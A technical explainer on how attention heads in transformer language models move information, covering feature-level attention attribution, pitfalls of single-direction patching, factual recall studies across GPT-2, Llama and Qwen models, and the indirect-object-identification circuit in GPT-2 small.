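Direct feature attribution holds the attention weights fixed, so it explains what a head copied from where it attended but not why it attended there. On many prompts, why it attended there is the more important question. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Their earlier method, which held attention weights fixed, showed only that the model answered "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally".

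Their extension splits up the score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ before the softmax. If a sparse autoencoder writes the states $x_i$ and $x_j$ as sums of features $d_m$ with strengths $f_m$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top \approx \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\; d_m W_Q W_K^\top d_n^\top$$

Each pair joins information about the current position to information about the source position. For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and, more specifically, to the name of an aunt or uncle. The exact score also has terms for the autoencoder's constant vector and its reconstruction error.

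The researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of the connection runs through head $h$:

$$f_s f_t \; \alpha^{(h)} \left( d_s W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} \right) \cdot d_t$$

With features at every layer, a connection can pass through at most one attention layer, so there is no need to search the many paths through successive heads.

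To test their explanation of why the model repeats "Sally" after "Aunt", researchers selected the heads that contributed most, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. They then removed the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally" only when computing these heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When the researchers also held all other heads' attention weights fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

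In another case, the choice of head carries the decisive information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", so the copied content hardly explains the difference. But different heads do the copying. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up a single head's output could also change the answer.

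These results are causal evidence for particular prompts, but the method doesn't fully explain the attention weights. Each weight depends on the scores of all source tokens, so a head may attend to one token because something lowered the scores of the others. The pairwise terms include these negative contributions, but researchers still have to look for them by hand. Reconstruction errors in the autoencoder also prevent some explanations. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, heads attended to an option that carried a "correct answer" feature, but these errors hid how the model had identified the correct option.

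### Patching a single direction

Researchers can test a proposed meaning more directly by patching only one direction of a vector. If a direction represents the city, replacing the vector's component along it should change the city and leave everything else the head wrote unchanged. Let $a$ be the vector in the run that receives the patch, $a'$ the vector from the other prompt, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched vector is

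$$a + \big[(a' - a)\cdot v\big]\, v$$

The direction may come from a sparse autoencoder or from the difference in average activations between two classes of prompt. It may also come from *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose component, when replaced, best produces the desired answer.

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a two-coordinate vector is $(0, 0)$ on the corrupted prompt and $(4, 0)$ on the clean one, and the later layers add only its second coordinate to the score. Replacing the whole vector has no effect, because the coordinate that could change the score is zero on both prompts and only the first coordinate differs.

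We now patch only along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two vectors differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along it, so the patch adds $(2, 2)$ to the corrupted vector. The second coordinate rises to 2, and so does the score. Patching either coordinate alone would have left the score unchanged. Patching along the diagonal changes it because the difference in the first coordinate, which the later layers ignore, shifts the second coordinate to a value it has on neither prompt.

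Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the name task. They used distributed alignment search on the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. This MLP lies between the heads that write the position signal and the name movers that use it, and earlier work had found no significant role for it. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, and they measured how much of the logit difference it removed.

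| What they patched | Logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden vector | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The part that does not affect the MLP's output | 0% |

The learned direction looks important, but replacing the whole vector slightly helped the model keep the right answer. The direction also loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot affect the output is removed. If the direction were genuinely important, one would expect its effect to survive this removal.

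MLPs are especially prone to this problem. GPT-2 small's MLPs compress 3,072 hidden values into 768 output values, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output. A single attention head expands 64 values to 768, which normally leaves no such directions. But part of the head's output may still have no effect on later layers, so patching one direction of that output can produce the same illusion.

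Researchers disagree about whether to call such a result an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues point out that in a small linear network, the distinction can depend on the choice of coordinates, since after a rotation the supposedly false direction takes the place of the true one. They argue that real models are different because a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest that every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. Their results are strong evidence against using the layer 8 direction to explain how GPT-2 handles ordinary prompts, but the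 direction can still be used to control the model's answer.

### When a learned direction outdoes the whole vector

A direction can also have a larger effect than the entire vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the training objective can produce this excess, so a larger effect does not necessarily mean that the direction isolates a concept especially well.

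Let $\Delta = a' - a$ be the difference between the two vectors and $w$ the gradient of the score. For a small change, patching along $v$ has the effect

$$e(v) \approx (w \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta)$$

If one splits the vector into perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the effect of replacing it whole. In the two-coordinate example, patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the score by 2, and patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 2. The sum is zero, as it should be. A part therefore exceeds the whole exactly when the remaining parts push the score the other way. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

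$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

This is larger than the whole vector's effect, $w \cdot \Delta$, unless the change and the gradient point in the same direction. An objective that always rewards larger effects will therefore favour a direction between the change and the gradient, whether or not that direction represents anything meaningful.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of distributed alignment search on the residual stream with the total effect of changing the prompt, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the final state, replacing the whole vector reproduces the total effect, so any larger effect is an excess. With its usual loss, distributed alignment search exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total, depending on the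 model. When they changed only the loss, so that training aimed for the total effect, the measured effect was typically within about 3 per cent of the total.

In six smaller models, patching a learned direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, patching the learned direction changed the answer although replacing the whole vector had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the total effect.

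Much of the excess came from changes in where later heads attended. A learned direction can make these heads attend more to the patched position, even if the natural difference between the prompts would not. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed 58 per cent of the summed excess, but only 10 per cent of the summed effect of whole-vector patches.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting each learned effect alongside the effect of replacing the whole vector at the same place, and repeating the measurement with attention held fixed. The comparison measures only the size of an effect, so a larger effect from a learned direction than from the whole vector doesn't prove the direction is wrong. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that removed 140.7 per cent of the logit difference, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole stream. They had separate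 evidence that the model uses this direction.

### Following a variable that the prompt never names

Many of the examples so far concern a name or city that appears in the prompt or the answer, but a model can also work out something that the text never states, such as the language of a passage. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied internal content that a model can put into words. Mazaheri (2026) reports in *Gathered, Not Admitted* that they found some attention heads that relay such content between positions, and that disabling these heads disrupts behaviour that depends on the relay. Mazaheri notes that they used the model's weights to choose the heads and disabled them at every position, so the experiment does not separate relaying content from writing it at the same position.

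Mazaheri's study tested whether the amount of content attention moves depends on what the task requires. Each prompt began with a table that assigned letters to languages, followed by a three-sentence passage in one of those languages. The text before the final instruction was the same in every version. In one version, the model had to give the letter for the passage's language. In a control version, it had to say whether the passage contained a question mark. In another version, it had to assume a different language and give that language's letter, which required using the table but not identifying the passage's language.

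The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Mazaheri read a layer's content with a *Jacobian lens*, which multiplies the layer's state by a matrix describing how changes at that layer affect the final state on average, then projects the result onto the vocabulary. Unlike direct logit attribution, the lens therefore includes an average estimate of later layers' effects. Mazaheri measured how highly the lens ranked the name of the passage's language at the end of the prompt.

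The language ranked higher when the task required it than in the control version, although the model answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly in both. Yet a linear classifier could identify the language in every version. Its accuracy in the control was 57.5 per cent, compared with at most 9 per cent when Mazaheri shuffled the labels. The presence of information in a state is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it for the current task.

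Mazaheri then patched in activations from a prompt with a passage in another language and read the lens three to five layers later. Patching the residual stream at layer 39 moved the new language up the ranking at least 17 times as much as patching at any layer below the middle of the network. Patching only that layer's attention output produced 85 per cent as large a shift as patching the whole stream, while patching the MLP output had the opposite effect. In the control version, the attention output's effect was about one-sixteenth as large. The contrast between layers appears on a logarithmic scale of rank but not on a percentile scale, which barely distinguishes first place from twenty-fifth.

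These measurements support the view that attention carries information about the language to the end of the prompt when the task requires it. They don't show where that information comes from, because patching parts of the passage had almost no effect. The evidence about attention also comes mainly from one model, in which only every fourth layer uses standard attention.

Results for single heads were less stable. On a second task, which involved tracking objects as they changed places, Mazaheri repeated the experiment with four random assignments of replacement prompts. Between 15 and 23 of 42 components had significant effects under each assignment, but only 14 did under all four. Of the 12 that had significant effects under only some assignments, 10 were individual heads with very small effects.

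The language task also shows that a component can change the readout without changing the answer much. If a patch replaces Japanese with Spanish, the model should look up Spanish in the original table and answer with its letter. Patching the residual stream at layer 39 produced the predicted letter in 29 of 80 pairs. Patching the attention output did so in one pair, and patching its most important head in none. Yet all three patches moved the lens readout by amounts within 12 per cent of one another. Patching the stream affected the predicted letter's score about six to seven times as much as patching the attention output or the head.

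Patching all 14 attention and MLP outputs in layers 36 to 42 together also had little effect on the answer. Mazaheri points out that outputs replaced at the same time may be inconsistent with one another, so the small effect doesn't prove that these outputs are unimportant. The answer may also depend on information that built up in the residual stream before those layers.

Finally, Mazaheri patched the stream at layer 39 but removed the direction that the lens associates with the new language. This eliminated between a third and a half of the predicted answers. Removing an equally large component in a random direction had almost no effect, and removing the directions for other languages had almost none on average. So the direction carries part of what the model uses, but at least half of the effect comes from something else in the stream, which Mazaheri did not identify.

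## How attention moves facts from the subject to the prediction

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a language model has to recover a fact from its weights. Attention could carry the company's identity, a collection of facts about the company, or only the owner's name from "Music" to "by". Researchers first developed a detailed account of this process in GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021). Tests on Llama and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025 support parts of that account and complicate others.

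### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

When Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject in 1,000 factual statements, the probability of the right answer fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean activations to measure how much of that loss each recovered. The table gives the largest average indirect effects, with MLP and attention outputs restored in windows of up to ten layers.

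| What they restored | Position | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | about 8 |

An effect at the last token of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model computes its prediction there. The new finding was the effect at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. MLPs have about four times the effect of attention at that position. Their effects are closer in size across the whole model, because attention has its largest effect at the last token of the prompt.

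The severing experiments described earlier also suggest that the middle MLPs turn the subject's early state into one that the rest of the model can use. Only states from the lowest layers depended on the later MLPs, while states from higher layers kept most of their effect without them. Severing attention showed no such pattern.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP takes in a state that identifies the subject and adds properties it has memorised. In their account, these properties build up at the subject's last token, and attention in the high layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. As a test, they changed the weights of one such MLP in GPT-2 XL to insert new answers, and on a standard benchmark the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

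A successful edit is weaker evidence than it looks, because editing weights outside the places that tracing picks out can also change a fact, as Geva and colleagues note, citing a 2023 study by Hase and others. The proposal also leaves open what selects the owner if "Music" accumulates everything the model has learned about the company.

### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Geva and colleagues studied how facts move from the subject to the prediction in two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and divided the recall of a fact into three steps.

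The first step is enrichment. Geva and colleagues projected the state at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and examined the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". To measure enrichment across many subjects, they collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and calculated the share of the 50 tokens that appeared among them. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For GPT-2 XL's raw embeddings, it averaged only 19.3 per cent, even using the highest-scoring token from each subject.

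They then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at this position. Removing early MLP outputs cut the share of related tokens by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent. This agrees with Meng and colleagues about the importance of MLPs, but here more of the effect comes from the early layers.

In the second step, information about the relation reaches the last position. Blocking attention to the tokens outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent, while blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent. Information about the relation arrived before information about the subject, regardless of which appeared first in the text. The state at "by" can therefore already contain information about ownership when a head there reads from "Music", and the head can use this information in its query.

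In the third step, extraction, attention reads from the enriched subject and writes the requested attribute at the last position. On this account, attention moves mainly "Apple" from "Music" to "by".

### How Geva and colleagues tested extraction

For each layer, Geva and colleagues projected the attention output at the last position $N$ onto the vocabulary and found the top token:

$$t' = \arg\max_t \; a_N^{(l)} \cdot e_t$$

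Here $e_t$ is the vector for token $t$. An extraction event occurs when $t'$ is the token that the model finally predicts. At least one layer's attention output produced such an event for 68.2 per cent of GPT-2 XL's prompts, which is the basis for the paper's summary that about 70 per cent of predictions follow this pattern. The MLP outputs did so for only 31.3 per cent.

They repeated the count with attention knockout at the last position.

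| Positions the last token could attend to | Prompts with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| Only itself and the subject's last token | 44.4% |
| Only positions outside the subject | 30.2% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% |
| Only the first token | 0% |

Two positions are enough for about two-thirds of the events. In the third row, the last position can't attend to the subject at all, so a strict reading of the three steps would predict a lower value. Some information about the subject may have moved to other tokens first. The relation alone may also sometimes be enough to rank the right answer first. For example, a head that favours "English" for all prompts about someone's language will often match the model's prediction without carrying any information about the person.

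Two further tests suggest that the heads do more than copy an answer from the subject's state. When that state was projected onto the vocabulary, the correct attribute had an average rank of 999.5, whereas in an extraction event it ranks first in the attention output. However, a few very poor ranks can dominate this average, and the state may contain the attribute in a form that the projection misses. In the second test, a causal intervention, Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers the subject's states from earlier layers, before enrichment was complete, and the extraction rate fell by up to half. Doing the same with the tokens outside the subject had a weaker effect.

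Part of the fact may even be in the head's own weights. If the rows of $E$ are the token vectors, the matrix

$$G^{(h)} = E\, W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} E^\top$$

has an entry for every pair of tokens, which measures how strongly head $h$ would raise the second token if it read only the first. In 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, some head had the correct attribute among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads supplied these mappings, most of them in layers 24 to 45. Such a head would convert the subject into the attribute as well as moving it. The calculation is approximate, because in a real run the head reads an enriched state and not a raw embedding.

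The remaining third of prompts may work in a similar way. An extraction event requires one layer's attention output to rank the answer above every other token. But several outputs could each raise the answer's score without ranking it first, and still make it the model's prediction when added together.

### Heads whose contributions add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found this kind of addition in Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023. They used a small set of handwritten prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens.

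Their main tool was direct logit attribution, with each head's contribution split by source token. Let $S$ be the subject's tokens, $R$ the relation's tokens and $u_a$ the output vector of the right answer. With the layer normalisation scale $\sigma$ held fixed, the two parts are

$$D_S = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{Nj}\, x_j W_V W_O \cdot u_a, \qquad D_R = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{Nj}\, x_j W_V W_O \cdot u_a$$

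Chughtai and colleagues average these over prompts with the same relation. They call a head a *subject head* if $D_S$ is more than ten times $D_R$, a *relation head* if $D_R$ is more than ten times $D_S$, and a *mixed head* otherwise.

Subject heads raise particular kinds of attribute whatever the prompt asks for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still substantially raises "basketball". Relation heads raise many answers of the requested kind. When a prompt asks for a landmark's country, they raise many countries, largely regardless of the landmark. Mixed heads read from both the subject and the relation. The information from the subject favours the right answer, while the information from the relation raises many candidates. The information from the relation often favours the right answer too, because information about the subject has already moved to the relation's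 tokens. The MLPs at the last position act much like relation heads and raise candidates of the requested kind.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3. If "no" has a fixed score of 1.5, neither component alone is enough to produce a "yes". The network then answers "no" for 4 and 9, where "yes" scores only 1, and "yes" for 12, where it scores 2.

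The table gives invented contributions to three logits for the Colosseum prompt.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Mixed head, from the subject | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mixed head, from the relation | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 6.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The subject head favours "Rome", and the relation head and the MLPs favour "Spain", but their combined output clearly favours "Italy". If these were the only three possible tokens, "Italy" would have a probability of 91 per cent, compared with 36 per cent from the subject head alone.

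Patching between two subjects misses relation heads, because their outputs hardly change with the subject. Replacing the relation head's output with the one from "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" would have an effect close to zero, even though the head adds 1.5 to "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads and found that performance didn't drop on average, which they take as evidence that these heads don't depend on the subject.

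Subject heads also complicate the idea of extraction, which Geva and colleagues describe as the last position using the relation to select one attribute from the subject. A subject head in Pythia that writes "basketball" in answer to a question about a country isn't using the relation to select an attribute. The only reason the model doesn't predict this irrelevant attribute is that nothing else in the sum supports it. But some subject heads attend to the subject more or less strongly depending on the relation, so a model may combine both methods.

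Most of this evidence comes from direct logit attribution, which measures only effects that reach the scores without passing through later components. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in briefer checks of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Facts that do not fit the two sites

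Meng and colleagues found the two sites in GPT-2 XL by averaging over many statements. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing and found that many individual facts show no clear separation between an early site for MLPs and a late one for attention. They report that the separation remains unclear even after averaging. It also disappeared when they traced grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". They conclude that MLPs and attention divide the work less regularly than Meng and colleagues proposed.

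Niu and colleagues also used Meng and colleagues' method to edit an MLP in GPT-2 XL so that the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". Given "Ottawa is the capital of", the edited model still continued with "Canada". In both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, edits about capitals almost always worked on the targeted wording, but they worked much less often when the prompt reversed the relation. Niu and colleagues argue that the MLPs store patterns of word use and that "knowledge" is the wrong name for these patterns.

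Chughtai and colleagues suggest a mechanical explanation for the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". The path they found from subject to prediction runs in one direction. The model enriches its representation of "Canada", and an attention head then reads that position and writes the capital. Strengthening this path doesn't help with a prompt that starts from the capital. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they didn't train a model to test it.

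### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* tested the original account more broadly by comparing 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The study restored activations at the subject's last token, using 100 factual prompts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLPs had the largest effects, as in Meng and colleagues' work. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a version of it further trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, the early attention outputs also had large effects.

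A severing experiment seemed to contradict this. The researchers severed the layers where effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the average indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, attention hardly matters in the two Qwen models, where it had mattered most when measured by restoration. The researchers suggest that information takes other routes when they sever one attention layer. Another reason is that restoring the state at "Music" leaves "Beats" corrupted. A later MLP at "Music" reads only the restored position, but an attention head there may draw mainly on "Beats". The head's output is then already close to its corrupted value, so severing it has almost no effect,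 even if its clean output is essential.

The third experiment avoids this problem. Starting from a clean run, the researchers set either the attention or the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. They call this knockout, but unlike attention knockout, it removes everything a module writes at that position. Their score was the number of the 50 highest-ranked tokens that were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing early MLP outputs caused a large drop in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the two small Qwen models, removing early attention outputs also caused a large drop.

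Restoration and this kind of knockout both change the whole attention output. Their agreement is good evidence that early attention helps build the subject's state in these Qwen models, though setting outputs to zero may exaggerate the drop.

The researchers go further and conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. Their experiments don't establish this, because the heads in those layers might instead gather information that later MLPs need to recall the facts. The heads may be combining the tokens of long names, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the early attention effects in Qwen remained stronger than in the GPT family when the researchers used only single-token subjects.

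The pattern doesn't follow model families exactly either. LLaMA-3.1-8B resembles the GPT models, but removing early attention outputs caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Restoring early attention outputs had a sizeable effect in GPT-2 Large, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's text gave inconsistent results. None of the design features that the researchers compared, such as MLP width, number of heads and vocabulary size, explained the differences.

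All three experiments concern attention at the end of the subject. They show that MLPs are not always the main source of enrichment, but they don't test how the added information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt.

### Several layers and more than one route

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) followed a subject's state through two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

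Their first operation finds the point at which the subject needs no further processing. They take the subject's state after some layer $\ell$ and use it in place of all the later ones:

$$h_{\text{subject}}^{(l)} \leftarrow h_{\text{subject}}^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every } l > \ell$$

The computation at the subject's tokens ends at the earliest $\ell$ for which the model still answers "German". Heads at later positions work as usual, except that they read the same frozen state in every layer.

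The second operation finds which earlier layers are necessary. Hochman and colleagues process the same prompt with "Bill Gates" as the subject, where the answer is "English", and save the activations. They then pass Merkel's state through only a chosen set of layers and give every skipped layer the activations for Gates. The search starts at the embedding and jumps as far ahead as it can without losing the right answer. In their example, a jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves "German". The search then continues from layer 4 until every layer left in the path is necessary.

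| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the answer becomes available | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer at which the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

These results support the idea that enrichment finishes early. They also contradict the view that a single layer retrieves a fact, since nearly all paths pass through several layers. The evidence that paths skip layers is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama, where two-thirds of the paths use every layer up to their end point.

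To find second paths, Hochman and colleagues let the search continue past the layer at which the answer first becomes available. These paths were longer and went deeper into the network. In about a third of prompts, the researchers could also join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They acknowledge that a model may never use these deeper paths on ordinary prompts. The depth also depends on the method. When they gave the skipped layers Merkel's own earlier state instead of activations for Gates, Llama's second paths ended at layer 17.7 on average, compared with 13.9.

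Three further tests are directly relevant to attention. In the first, Hochman and colleagues waited until the end of the path, then replaced the subject's state in all later layers with the one for Gates. The model did not give the right answer in more than 99 per cent of cases. Only attention can move information from the subject's position to another, so it must carry information from the subject to the last token, or to a token in between, after enrichment, as in Geva and colleagues' third step. However, this test disrupts the model more than blocking attention does, because the heads may copy an answer about the wrong person.

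In the second test, Hochman and colleagues checked whether the finished state is sufficient. They gave this enriched state to all later layers but used activations for Gates in all earlier ones. Llama then failed in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56.1 per cent. In those cases, later positions apparently also need information from the subject at earlier layers.

The third test shows where this transfer happens. In 50.1 per cent of Llama's main paths and 63.8 per cent of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass correct information from the subject to later tokens. About 15 per cent of all paths needed such a transfer in the first layer, where the model is unlikely to have worked out the attribute. Attention probably passes on the subject's identity at some depths and the attribute at others. The three steps of recall therefore overlap in these models, and a single late transfer explains only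 some of the prompts.

Hochman and colleagues replaced whole layers, so their results don't separate the effects of attention and MLPs within a layer or show which heads transfer the facts.

### The relation in the outputs of single heads

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and in Qwen3 4B. They gave each model a whole sentence with the names of two related entities blanked out, such as one describing the wife of an actor and the mother of two people. The model filled in the first blank, and they recorded each head's output just before it filled in the second.

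They trained a linear classifier to identify the relation, such as "child", from these vectors. It saw five examples of each relation and chose among five relations, so random guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Separate output of each head | 89.7–91.1% |
| Full attention state | 75.1–86.8% |
| Each head's contribution from the subject's last token | 64.6–65.3% |

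The separate head outputs do better than the full state, which suggests that adding them together obscures some of the information. But the comparison isn't quite even, because Popovič and Färber selected the 3,000 most useful values per relation, and the separate head outputs contain many more values to choose from.

The low accuracy in the last row suggests that much of the information about the relation comes from tokens other than the subject's last token. This fits the findings that the relation arrives separately in GPT-2 and that Pythia has relation heads. The subject's own contribution still does far better than guessing, perhaps because some kinds of subject take part in only a few relations. The subject's last token may also have absorbed information from the text before it.

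Some relations were much easier to identify than others. Choosing among 16 relations, the classifier for the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 99.2 out of 100 on "constellation" but only 39.8 on "part of". The score accounts for both false alarms and misses. Precision tended to be lower for relations with many possible answers and higher for those where a few heads supplied most of the evidence. Popovič and Färber also checked whether the classifier was just detecting typical words, such as "bridge" for the relation "crosses". Only 5 to 8 per cent of its errors closely fit this pattern.

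Popovič and Färber show that head outputs in newer models contain information about the relation at the point of recall, but not that the model uses it. They did not replace any outputs, so their accuracies do not measure indirect effects.

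## How attention retrieves entities named in the prompt

Some prompts already contain their answer. For a model to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", attention must select "Mary" over "John" and copy it.

A single attention head seems unable to both copy names and select the right one. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) examined small transformers without MLPs on a simplified version of this task. A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5. The head could copy names, but it attended to both about equally. In a one-layer model, the query at the last position depends only on the token there and its position, which are the same whichever name occurs twice. In a deeper model, an earlier head can bring information about which name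 is repeated to the last position.

### The name task in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small solves this task, which they call indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". They built sentences from 15 templates with random names. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

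They started from the scores and worked backwards with path patching. They took the replacement activations from sentences in which all three names are different. They assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads to seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Group | Heads | Writes at | Reads mainly from | Passes on |
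|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
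| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | mostly a name, if the name movers fail |

#### Heads that write the name

Path patching to the final state of the residual stream identified the name movers and the negative name movers. Replacing a name mover's output lowered the logit difference, while replacing a negative name mover's raised it. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score.

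Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads copy names, separately from where they attend. They took the state at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name, then projected the result onto the vocabulary. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the output first, and the figure was 98 per cent. They speculate that these negative heads protect the model from large losses when it is confidently wrong.

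#### Heads that steer the name movers

The name movers can copy "John" equally well, so something has to direct them to "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified the four S-inhibition heads by path patching to the name movers' queries. When they patched all four along this path, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads could send two kinds of signal to the name movers. A token signal would reduce their attention to the name "John" wherever it occurs, while a position signal would reduce their attention to the place where "John" first occurred, whatever name is there. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences that changed one signal, the other, or both. For example, swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The table gives the logit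 difference between "Mary" and "John" after each patch.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Avoid an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Avoid "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let $p$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. Let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the three token signals, from top to bottom. The results then roughly follow

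$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

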